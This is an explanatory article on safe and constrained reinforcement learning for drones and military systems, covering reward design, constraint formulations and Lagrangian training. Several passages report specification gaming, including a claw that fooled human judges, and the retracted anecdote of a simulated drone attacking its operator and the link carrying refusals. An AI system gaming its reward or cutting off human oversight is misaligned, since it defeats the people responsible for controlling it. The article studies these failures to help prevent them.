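# Safety-critical reinforcement learning and autonomous military systems

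## Background: learning by trial and error where mistakes can kill

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Researchers have used the method to play Go, control the plasma in fusion reactors and fly drones. Safety-critical reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this when some outcomes, such as a collision, must be rare or never happen. Its main applications include aircraft and drones, and armed forces are among the organisations most interested in these uses.

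### A drone that must cross a wood

Suppose a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, has to cross a wood and land in a clearing on the far side. The state at any instant consists of the drone's position, speed and tilt, and the position of every tree. The drone's sensors capture only part of the state, since trees block the camera's view of what is behind them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that uses drones as a running example, counts this "partial observability" among the engineering realities that the mathematics has to account for. From the sensor readings, the controller chooses an action, which is a command to the motors or to the autopilot beneath it. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy. In current work it is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical parameters are adjusted during training. After each action,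 the state changes and the training software issues a reward, which is a single number. Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, built a drone very similar to this one, but without the landing. Their policy receives a small depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, together with the drone's velocity, attitude, height, last command and offset from the goal. A hundred times a second, it outputs total thrust and the desired roll, pitch and yaw, which an ordinary flight controller turns into motor speeds. The reward is a weighted sum of seven terms. The drone earns points for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, and loses points for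 collisions, closing too fast on an obstacle and jerky commands. The other two terms keep speed and height within limits. The team found the weights by experiment.

A drone that took the largest reward available at each instant would fly badly, because a burst of speed that pays now can make the next trunk unavoidable. The quantity to maximise is therefore the discounted return,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

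where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the drone takes a hundred steps a second. A collision one second ahead then weighs about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a collision five seconds ahead less than 1 per cent. The discount factor thus fixes how far ahead consequences count. Gusts and sensor noise make every flight different, so training aims at the expected return, the average over many flights.

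Training begins with parameters that are close to random, so the first flights crash into the first tree they reach. The software flies the current policy many times and records what happened. For each action, it estimates whether the return that followed was better or worse than usual from that state. It then shifts the parameters slightly to make the better actions more probable, and repeats the process. The actions must include some randomness, called exploration, because the data contain nothing about manoeuvres the policy never tries. Zhang and colleagues used a common algorithm of this kind, proximal policy optimisation, in which a second network (the "critic") estimates the usual return from each state and each update can change the policy only a little.

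This loop mostly runs in simulation because it needs so many failed flights. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 simulated quadrotors at once, which together made 100,000 decisions per simulated second, more than any test range could supply. Alec Koppel, a US Army researcher, told The Robot Report that data for ground robots is also costly to acquire. Designers can also compute rewards from information that a simulator has but no sensor provides, such as the exact distance to the nearest obstacle.

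The choice of reward greatly affects how well a drone learns to reach a goal. Zhang and colleagues compared different rewards while keeping the task and training scenes the same. When they rewarded the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, the drone reached the goal in 35 per cent of simulated trials at 5 metres per second. It kept flying into U-shaped pockets of obstacles, where any way out led briefly away from the goal. Rewarding the reduction in the length of the shortest open path raised the success rate to 68 per cent, and adding a penalty for closing too fast on an obstacle raised it to 94 per cent.

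### What a learned controller changes

Under the standard definition, given in Knight's *Safety Critical Systems*, a system is safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. Knight's examples include aircraft flight control and weapons. A light drone in an empty wood barely meets this definition, but the same drone over a road does, as does a larger aircraft sharing the sky with crewed ones.

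Engineers have traditionally written such controllers by hand, as a chain of modules: one builds a map from the sensor data, another plans a path through it, and a third follows the path. Hand-written controllers are not always safer than learned ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested a well-known modular planner, Ego-Planner, in unfamiliar simulated scenes, it succeeded in 71 per cent of trials at 3 metres per second but in fewer than 1 per cent at 5, because mapping and replanning took too long. Their own drone, which combined a learned policy with a safety filter (a component that corrects dangerous commands), succeeded in 96 per cent at the higher speed. There is a real case for learning, but a learned policy takes away much of the engineer's ability to know in advance what the controller will do.

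An inspector can read the logic of a hand-written planner. If the drone turned left, the inspector can find the line of code responsible and compare it with the requirement. The learned policy is an array of numbers, and no line in it corresponds to "keep off the trunks", so an inspector has to rely largely on running the policy and watching what the drone does.

Watching a policy perform also has limits, because its behaviour depends on the conditions in which it was trained. NavRL, another learned controller in the same comparison, had a success rate of 43 per cent at 3 metres per second and 5 per cent at 5 metres per second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to NavRL's training in tidier scenes. This comparison calls for some caution because they chose the test scenes themselves, but their own drone shows a similar weakness. They trained it only among stationary obstacles, and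 it succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated trials among dense moving ones. Most of the failures came from obstacles that approached outside the camera's view. Such a difference between training and use is called distribution shift.

Training raises the reward by whatever means the reward allows, including means the designer never considered. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, most of them first-hand. In the best known, researchers trained a policy on a boat-racing game and used the game's points as the reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In another case, people judged from video whether a robotic claw had grasped an object, and training produced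 a claw that hovered between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it.

Agents can exploit errors in a simulator in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, over the hiders' walls, because the physics let a player push itself along without touching the ground. They also describe a simulated humanoid that fell over and slid along on its hips once the researchers had removed the rule that ended a run after a fall. These anecdotes were selected because they are striking, so they cannot show how often this behavior occurs, but they do show that it can occur even with a sensible-looking reward or a human judge.

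The drone in the wood could fail in the same ways. A reward for every metre flown towards a marker would encourage flying in circles. The path-length reward avoids this because the drone gains and loses about the same amount over a full lap. But Zhang and colleagues counted a flight as a success once the drone came within 5 metres of the goal, and training on that criterion does not encourage landing. If the simulator let a rotor pass through thin twigs unharmed, training would probably produce a policy that flies through them.

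Even with a faultless reward and a faultless simulator, ordinary reinforcement learning can choose a policy that sometimes fails badly, because it maximizes the average return. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives an example from Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another returns 310 every time. (The expected returns omit a small term common to both policies.) Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first policy because its average is one point higher. In the drone example, this would mean choosing a policy that crosses the wood slightly faster on average but occasionally hits a tree at full speed.

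### Safety in training and safety in use

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Respecting them during learning is a rather different problem from respecting them during deployment.

Safety in training concerns the damage that exploration does while the policy is still bad, whereas safety in use concerns what the finished policy does once people depend on it. Safety in training matters whenever a policy learns on a real machine, since random commands to a real helicopter will eventually destroy it. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández proposed starting from a mediocre but robust behaviour and improving it from experience. They tested the method on helicopter hovering, among other tasks.

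For a policy that learns in a simulator, only safety in use matters directly. A simulated crash uses only a moment of computing time, and the penalties for crashing teach the policy to avoid trees. Avoiding crashes during simulated training therefore has no value in itself. Safety in training matters again if engineers refine the policy on the real aircraft or let it keep learning in service.

Policies, however, also have to be safe outside the simulator. Recent drone experiments suggest that policies trained in simulation often work in the real world. Zhang and colleagues flew a drone with such a policy through a real forest for more than 35 metres at an average of 7 metres per second. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, flew a simulator-trained policy outdoors without retraining, on a type of drone and among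 obstacles not included in the training. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports an 86 per cent success rate in simulation and then 20 real flights, covering 589 metres, without a collision. The results in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) are more mixed. The drone reached its goal in 14 of 17 real flights, and did worse in arenas with plants and screens than among plain poles.

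Twenty flights without a collision are good evidence that the approach works but weak evidence that it is safe. They are statistically compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent per flight, which would be unacceptable over a road.

### Where the subject comes from

Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes deals with a single controller that has several objectives. Its publisher, Routledge, gives the examples of keeping delays and losses low and throughput high, which are typical concerns in communication networks. Altman handles conflicts between objectives by maximising one quantity while holding others within fixed limits. If the designer has a complete model of the system and the number of states is small, standard optimisation methods find the best policy exactly, without trial and error.

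Reinforcement learning researchers meanwhile approached risk in several ways, which García and Fernández sorted into two branches in a 2015 survey. The first changes what the learner maximises, for instance by scoring policies on their worst case, penalising variable returns or imposing a constraint. The second keeps the objective and changes how the learner explores, using a teacher, demonstrations or a running measure of risk.

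Deep learning then made it possible to train policies on camera images, where the number of possible states is far too large for the exact methods. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) cite work from 2017 and 2018 that brought constraints into this setting, and they describe the constrained formulation as the prevalent one today. However, they write that the resulting policies respect their constraints "at least approximately", and much of the later research tries to make up for this loss of exactness.

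### Military uses, narrow and broad

Militaries might use reinforcement learning for flight control (holding an aircraft steady and on course), navigation, collision avoidance, manoeuvring near other aircraft, and decision aids that propose plans to a person. Learned controllers have already flown on full-size military aircraft. For decision aids, RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* reports considerable interest in using reinforcement learning to plan missions, including choosing routes. One attraction is that the simulated environment is relatively simple and a human planner considers the output. Koppel expects robots trained with reinforcement learning to help soldiers with exploration and reconnaissance.

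Many autonomous military systems don't use reinforcement learning. A drone that follows stored waypoints under a fixed control law is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but it has no policy to train. CNA's *AI AND AUTONOMY IN WAR*, an older study from a US research organisation, described the military applications of its day as machines performing specific, pre-programmed tasks. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether a system raises the problems of learned controllers.

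When reinforcement learning is considered for a military task, the size of the task matters more than the branch of service. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study prepared for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, distinguishes narrow applications, which address smaller problems, from broad ones, which cover a large process with many steps that ends in a few consequential decisions by a commander. Broad applications face several obstacles. The US Department of Defense lacks specialists and struggles to keep those it has. Larger applications also need more data, so the department may be able to train only narrow systems. People are reluctant to trust decisions whose basis they cannot see, especially when the process is too large for a human to evaluate. The team found remedies in the literature for many of the individual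 difficulties, but none that covered all those a broad application would probably face. They advise starting with narrow problems.

The advice fits the drone in the wood fairly well. The drone's simulator uses known physics and can produce as much data as anyone wants, and an observer can tell whether the drone hit a tree without understanding the network. Campaign planning has neither advantage, because its simulator would have to model an opponent, and a bad recommendation may look like a good one until long after the commander has acted on it.

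For a narrow controller, engineers first write the safety requirement as a constraint and train a policy under it. They then guard the policy while it operates, check it in new conditions and at larger scale, and search for remaining failures. Flight tests follow, and then a decision on whether the evidence is enough.

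## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint

The drone in the wood learned to avoid trees because its designers penalized collisions in its reward. A designer who wants a firmer rule can increase that penalty, or take safety out of the reward and state it as a separate condition that the policy must meet. Research on safe reinforcement learning mostly takes the second approach, because a penalty does not set a limit on how often the policy may break the rule.

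### What a penalty leaves open

A penalty lets a policy trade safety against other rewards. Suppose a drone loses 100 points for a collision, and flying through a tight gap between two trunks saves time worth 2 points. A policy that maximises its expected return will take the gap whenever the chance of a collision is below 2 per cent. That threshold is the ratio of two numbers in the reward, and nobody chose it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns similarly about a 100-point penalty. It adds that a policy may also choose a collision because training produced a poor estimate of the return in unfamiliar states.

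*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) estimates, for several published reward functions, how many kilometres a car must drive per collision before the reward favours driving over staying parked. Even the strictest of these functions would favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One argument for a lighter collision penalty is that a heavy one can teach a policy that drives badly never to move. But the penalty then has to increase as the policy improves.

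Zhang and colleagues found their seven weights by experiment, which gets harder as rules are added. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a search over seven possible values for each rule's weight, so there were 7 combinations for one rule, 49 for two and 343 for three. The share of combinations that gave an acceptable policy shrank with each added rule.

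Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which the task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight c means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0 degrees, which is safe but gives the worst possible score on the task. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c gives 30 degrees. A correct weight usually exists in convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

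In reinforcement learning, a fixed penalty may fail to produce the best policy that a constraint allows. Suppose a drone can take a fast route worth 10 points, on which it strays out of its permitted area on 10 per cent of flights, or a slow route worth 8 points, on which it never does. The rule allows it to stray on 5 per cent of flights. The best permitted policy takes each route half the time and earns 9 points on average. With a penalty of p points per breach, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.1p, so the drone always takes the fast route if p is below 20 and always takes the slow one if p is above 20. At exactly 20, every mixture scores the same, including taking the fast route every time. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a well-chosen weight is enough. The belief can fail because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy without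 randomness, while a constrained one may not. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) likewise gives a problem whose best policy no weighted sum of rewards can produce. An aviation authority might well object to an aircraft that chooses at random whether to take a risk. If so, it should ask for a different kind of constraint, because a limit on the average breach rate permits such behaviour.

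For someone who has to judge a controller, the most useful argument in Ramirez and colleagues is about accountability. A policy either meets a stated limit or doesn't, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the rule, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, such as the smooth commands in the drone's reward, and they exempt from their criticism penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit. Penalties on the excess can work, although *CSPO* (2026) notes that the smooth versions typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity.

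In a recent study of simulated air missions, training with explicit safety constraints greatly reduced violations. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained policies to propose mission plans in a commercial wargame. The plans had to bring crewed aircraft home, preserve a fuel reserve and stay out of closed airspace. The reward included points for aircraft survival but ignored closed airspace. A policy trained on the reward alone broke a limit in 1,325 of 3,000 test missions. In 1,000 of those, aircraft entered closed airspace, where routes earned slightly more reward. The other 325 missions lost crewed aircraft, even though survival earned points. Policies trained with four methods that capped the average violation rate broke a limit in 12 to 203 of 3,000 missions, depending on the method, but earned somewhat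 less reward.

### Reward, cost and budget

The standard statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the subject of Altman's book. It has the states, actions, chance transitions and reward of an ordinary Markov decision process. To these it adds a cost c(s, a), which is a second number issued at each step, and a budget d. The cost is zero when nothing unsafe happens and positive when something does. In a form that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call one of the most popular, the task is to find the policy that solves

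maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + βc₁ + β²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E means the average over all the flights the policy might make, and β is a discount factor for costs. There can be several costs, each with its own budget, so that a policy that never leaves its permitted area cannot spend the unused allowance on overstressing the wings.

As with rewards, discounting gives distant events little weight, so a policy could meet a discounted budget and still crash on most landings. For a flight of fixed length, the designer can set β to 1, as in the formulas below.

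A CMDP may also have no solution, because no policy meets the budget. This is useful to know, and a penalty would hide it by returning the least bad compromise. A policy can also often meet its budget by doing nothing. In two of the five scenarios of Bagci and colleagues, safe and effective plans existed, but most of the constrained policies recommended staying on the ground. A policy's safety results therefore need to be reported together with its task performance.

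### The main kinds of constraint

Write C for the total cost of one flight, c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T, where T is the last step. The constraint in the CMDP above is then a limit on the expected total cost:

E[C] ≤ d

A constraint on expected cumulative cost is the easiest kind to train under, because cost adds up the same way reward does. But it limits only the average, so many small breaches and one enormous breach can count the same.

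A limit on the probability of any violation ignores size and counts flights:

P(the state is unsafe at one or more steps) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.01, at least 99 flights in 100 must stay in the safe region from start to finish. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) argue that many requirements in robotics, such as a cap on the chance of hitting an obstacle during a flight, naturally take this form. They trained a policy under such a limit and flew it on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone.

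Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks at the bad end of the distribution. For α = 0.99 it is the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of flights:

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / (1 − α) } ≤ d

The minimisation finds the threshold z that separates the worst flights from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those flights exceed z. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods with CVaR limits produced fewer violations than methods that limited the expected cost.

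A limit at every step allows no averaging at all:

P(cₜ ≤ ξₜ) = 1 for every step t

Here ξₜ is the largest cost allowed at step t. It can change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues observe that policies trained to satisfy requirements with probability 1 are usually safer but usually earn less reward.

Some rules concern order and timing, which are hard to express as a sum of costs. Temporal logic expresses them with operators such as G ("at all times from now on") and F ("at some time from now on"). The rule G(height ≥ 100 m) requires a drone to stay at or above 100 m. The rule G(link lost → F returning home) means that whenever the drone loses its radio link, it must at some point head home. This rule sets no deadline, so engineers use extended versions of the logic that can, with operators such as F within 30 seconds. A designer can require the formula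 to hold on every flight, or with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Such formulas are also the starting point for shields, the filters that block forbidden actions in operation.

### A thousand flights over an altitude floor

Suppose two policies each fly 1,000 flights with an altitude floor, and the cost of a flight is the time spent below the floor. Policy A spends 0.1 seconds below it on every flight. Policy B spends 100 seconds below it on one flight and none on the other 999. Both average 0.1 seconds per flight, but the worst 1 per cent of flights, which is ten flights, average 0.1 seconds for A and 10 seconds for B.

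| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B | Which passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time below the floor is at most 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | Both |
| At most 1% of flights go below the floor | 100% | 0.1% | B |
| The worst 1% of flights average at most 1 s | 0.1 s | 10 s | A |
| No flight is below the floor at any step | Broken | Broken | Neither |
| Every dip below the floor ends within 1 s | Met | Broken | A |

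The engineer can't tell from the mathematics alone which policy is better, and has to know why the floor is there before choosing the constraint. If the floor keeps the aircraft clear of hills, spending 100 seconds below it may well end in a crash, while a dip of a tenth of a second probably only uses up a little margin. If the floor is the boundary of someone else's airspace and every breach triggers an investigation, policy A is unusable.

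An average failure rate can also hide failures concentrated in one kind of condition. Bagci and colleagues give the example of a planner who faces easy and hard situations equally often and has a budget that allows it to break a limit in 5 per cent of cases. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 and never breaks the limit in the easy situation, but breaks it 10 per cent of the time in the hard one. Standing down earns 0.3 and never breaks the limit. If the budget applies to the average across both situations, the planner can use the cautious plan in both. If it applies to each situation separately, the planner has to stand down in the hard one, and the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.55. One of their trained policies broke a limit in 3.4 per cent of its test missions overall, within its 5 per cent budget, but in 17 per cent of the missions in a single scenario.

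### Converting one kind into another

An engineer may have a safety requirement written as one type of constraint and software designed for another. Wachi and colleagues compared seven constraint formulations, not including CVaR, and proved three theorems about converting between them.

Two of the theorems rest on the idea of a remaining budget. Suppose a flight may spend at most 2 seconds in total below the floor. After a dip of half a second, 1.5 seconds remain. Keeping the total within 2 seconds is the same as never letting a step cost more than what is left. A limit on the total is therefore a special case of a limit at every step, where the limit is the remaining budget. With discounting, the balance η starts at d and follows

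ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / β

One theorem applies this to expected costs and the other to limits that must hold with probability 1, but neither turns an average into a guarantee. The converted limit is a running balance, so a specification cannot state it as a fixed number, and the policy needs it as an input. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that adds the balance to the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the balance is negative.

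The remaining theorem concerns the probability of any violation, which is hard to work with directly. This probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps per flight, because a flight with a violation has at least one such step. Capping the expected number at 0.001 therefore guarantees that at most 0.1 per cent of flights have a violation. However, a policy can meet the 0.1 per cent limit and still far exceed the cap. At a hundred steps a second, policy B's one bad flight contains 10,000 unsafe steps, which averages 10 per flight over all its flights. Policy B meets the 0.1 per cent limit exactly but exceeds the cap by a factor of 10,000. Bagci and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each mission a cost of 1 if it broke any limit and 0 otherwise. The expected cost then equals the violation probability, but the cost no longer distinguishes a slight breach from a disaster.

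### From a loss to a sensor reading

These formulas can be used only after someone has defined the cost. To define it, an engineer starts with a loss, meaning an outcome people want to prevent, and identifies the condition of the aircraft that could lead to it, which is called the hazard. The engineer then finds a quantity whose value marks where the hazard begins, and an instrument that can measure that quantity.

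| Loss | Hazard | Limit | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision | Aircraft too close to turn away in time | Separation distance | Radar, camera or exchanged positions |
| Crash into the ground | Too low to recover from a gust | Altitude floor | Radar altimeter |
| Structural failure | Manoeuvre too violent for the wings | Load factor | Accelerometer |
| Injury to bystanders | Aircraft outside the cleared area | Geofence | Satellite navigation |

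Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. A geofence is a boundary on a map that the aircraft must not cross.

The limit has to take effect well before any harm occurs. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a penalty for collisions alone treats a near miss the same as a comfortable pass, so the agent can't learn from near misses. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a common remedy that uses two distances. The agent begins to incur cost at the larger distance, and reaching the smaller one counts as a collision and ends the run.

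The larger distance depends mainly on the drones' closing speed and reaction time. If two drones approach each other at a combined 20 metres per second and take 1.5 seconds to detect each other and turn away, they cover 30 metres in that time. Adding 3 metres for position error and 1 metre for the size of the drones gives a limit of 34 metres. At twice the closing speed, the limit would be 64 metres, so a limit on time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) often suits the hazard better than a fixed distance.

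A cost of 1 for each step below the floor measures time spent there, while a cost equal to the depth below the floor penalises deeper descents more. A simulator can compute either cost from the true height, but in flight only the altimeter reading is available. If it is 5 metres too high, a policy can satisfy the constraint on every reading while flying 5 metres below the floor. Engineers therefore raise the floor used in the constraint by the expected sensor error.

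Some limits do not have to be learned. Bagci and colleagues could compute before a mission whether a planned route crossed closed airspace, and some of their methods removed such routes from the policy's options. Whether an aircraft would stray into closed airspace depended on events during the mission, so they still treated straying as a cost.

### Rules that do not reduce to a reading

Two rules in the law of armed conflict apply to any weapon system but do not fit this scheme. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on conduct and intention, such as whether he is trying to surrender, and an image classifier trained on human labels only reproduces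 the labellers' earlier judgements about such cases. Proportionality compares predicted civilian harm with predicted military advantage, which have no common unit. A programmer who wrote it as a cost function would have to decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, which would reintroduce the penalty weight where it is hardest to defend.

Some policy requirements can be written as constraints. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) summarises the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for limits on where and for how long a system operates. Those limits can become a geofence and a timer. The directive also requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. An engineer can check that the software waits for a person's approval, but cannot use sensors to check that the person exercised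 judgement.

Other rules are clear, but nobody can detect a breach in flight. A drone should keep away from power lines, yet a thin wire may not show up in its depth image. A simulator has the position of every wire, so a policy can train under the constraint there. On a real flight, the recorded cost would stay at zero until the collision, so a cost of zero is evidence of safety only if the sensors would have detected a breach. A geofence has the same weakness when satellite navigation is jammed or falsified.

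### The drone that "attacked" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone trained in simulation to destroy air-defence missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After further training that deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that relayed the refusals.

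None of this happened, even in simulation. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), he had described a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force said that it had run no such simulation. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible, but Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that it could have happened as described. For reinforcement learning to produce this behaviour, the simulator would have had to let the drone attack the operator and the tower, and the drone would have had to try those attacks during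 training and score better afterwards. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on military AI, told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in such systems usually comes from taking directions literally or finding loopholes in the reward, and gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing.

The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but it illustrates a badly stated objective. The imagined reward gave points for destroyed sites whether or not anyone had approved the attack, so each refusal meant fewer points. The penalty added later covered one way of preventing refusals but not others.

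Writing the rule as a constraint would not necessarily have helped. A constraint that allowed no harm to the operator would still have permitted the attack on the tower. The wording of the rule matters more. If the rule is "do not attack after a refusal", the drone benefits from cutting the link because no refusal can then arrive. It gains nothing from doing so if the rule is "attack only after an approval", because silence then counts as a refusal.

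## Training a policy under the constraint

Once engineers have written the safety requirement as a cost with a budget, training has to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible within that budget. The most common method puts a penalty back into the reward but adjusts the penalty's weight during training, so designers don't have to guess it. This method still has some of the weaknesses of penalties.

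### The Lagrangian method

Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π over a flight, J_C(π) its expected cost and d the budget. The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, combines them into one objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative. A policy loses λ points for each unit of cost above the budget and gains λ points for each unit below it.

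Training alternates between two updates. The policy update holds the multiplier fixed and improves the policy. The term λd is the same for every policy, so this step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r, as Kushwaha and colleagues show in their derivation. Any standard algorithm will do, including the proximal policy optimisation that trained the drone in the wood. The multiplier update then measures the average cost of recent flights and changes the price:

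λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The price rises while the policy overspends and falls while it underspends.

For any nonnegative λ, the maximum of L over all policies is an upper limit on the reward a policy can get within the budget. This is because the second term of L is zero or positive for any policy that stays within the budget, so L is at least as large as that policy's reward. The multiplier update moves λ in the direction that lowers the upper limit. If the lowest upper limit equals the best reward available within the budget, the "duality gap" is zero, and minimizing the limit over λ gives that reward.

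### Two routes and a price of 6

Suppose a drone can take a fast route, which earns 10 points and incurs a cost of 1, or a slow route, which earns 4 points at no cost. The budget is an average cost of 0.2 per flight. If the drone takes the fast route on a share p of its flights, its average reward is 4 + 6p points and its average cost is p. The best permitted policy therefore sets p to 0.2 and earns an average of 5.2 points per flight.

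The combined objective is

L = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.2) = 4 + 0.2λ + (6 − λ)p

Only the last term depends on the policy. If λ is below 6, the learner always goes fast and L is 10 − 0.8λ. If λ is above 6, it always goes slow and L is 4 + 0.2λ. The two lines cross at λ = 6, where both equal 5.2, so the duality gap is zero. But, as with a fixed penalty, every value of p gives the same L when λ is exactly 6.

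In an example run of the two updates, λ starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the learner finds the best policy each round, going slow when the routes tie. It goes fast for the first eight rounds, and λ climbs by 0.8 a round to 6.4. It then goes slow, and λ falls by 0.2 a round until it reaches 5.8. One fast round lifts λ to 6.6, and the pattern then repeats with one fast round in every five. The average cost over each cycle is exactly 0.2, but no round has a policy close to the best one. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary round of this cycle has a one in five chance of keeping a policy whose cost is five times the budget.

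A neural network changes gradually, so p oscillates smoothly instead of jumping, but the cause is the same. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the budget, even when the cost is already falling. By the time the cost reaches the budget, the multiplier is at its peak and pushes the cost well below the budget.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that flights made while the multiplier keeps updating satisfy the constraints in the long run and earn close to the best possible reward. They could not prove the same of the policy at any single moment. They therefore give the policy the multiplier as an extra input, train it across many multiplier values, and keep updating the multiplier in service. The two-route drone would then take the fast route on about every fifth flight. This method is mathematically sound, but an assessor would have to approve a controller whose choice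 of route depends on its earlier flights.

Even with perfect training, this drone would have an unsafe event on one flight in five, because the budget allows it. That may be acceptable if the event is a brief excursion over an empty field, but if it is a collision, the budget is too high, and no training algorithm can correct that.

### Damping the multiplier

Control engineers have long dealt with this kind of oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual multiplier update is an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. A badly tuned one makes the cost and the multiplier rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, and they saw this pattern in their training curves. They replaced the update with the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule common in industrial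 control:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The first term is proportional to Δ, the amount by which the cost currently exceeds the limit. The second is proportional to I, the running sum of Δ, and is the old update. The third is proportional to ∂, the rise in cost since the last round, so the multiplier can increase before the policy breaks the limit. When the cost falls, ∂ is zero. The three K values set the strength of each term. The second term is still needed because it removes small violations that would otherwise persist.

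Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards. The plain method oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. With a walking robot with 12 joints, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot received less reward. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

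The rule's settings must be tuned to the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the correct λ is also ten times higher, and the same settings adjust λ too slowly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost term so that reward and cost influence the network's updates about equally when λ is 1.

But Sootla and colleagues, whose method adds the remaining budget to the state, found no significant difference between the PID rule and the plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning (*Saute RL*, 2022). Damping probably helps when oscillation is the main problem, but it does not help a policy that has not learned where the hazards are.

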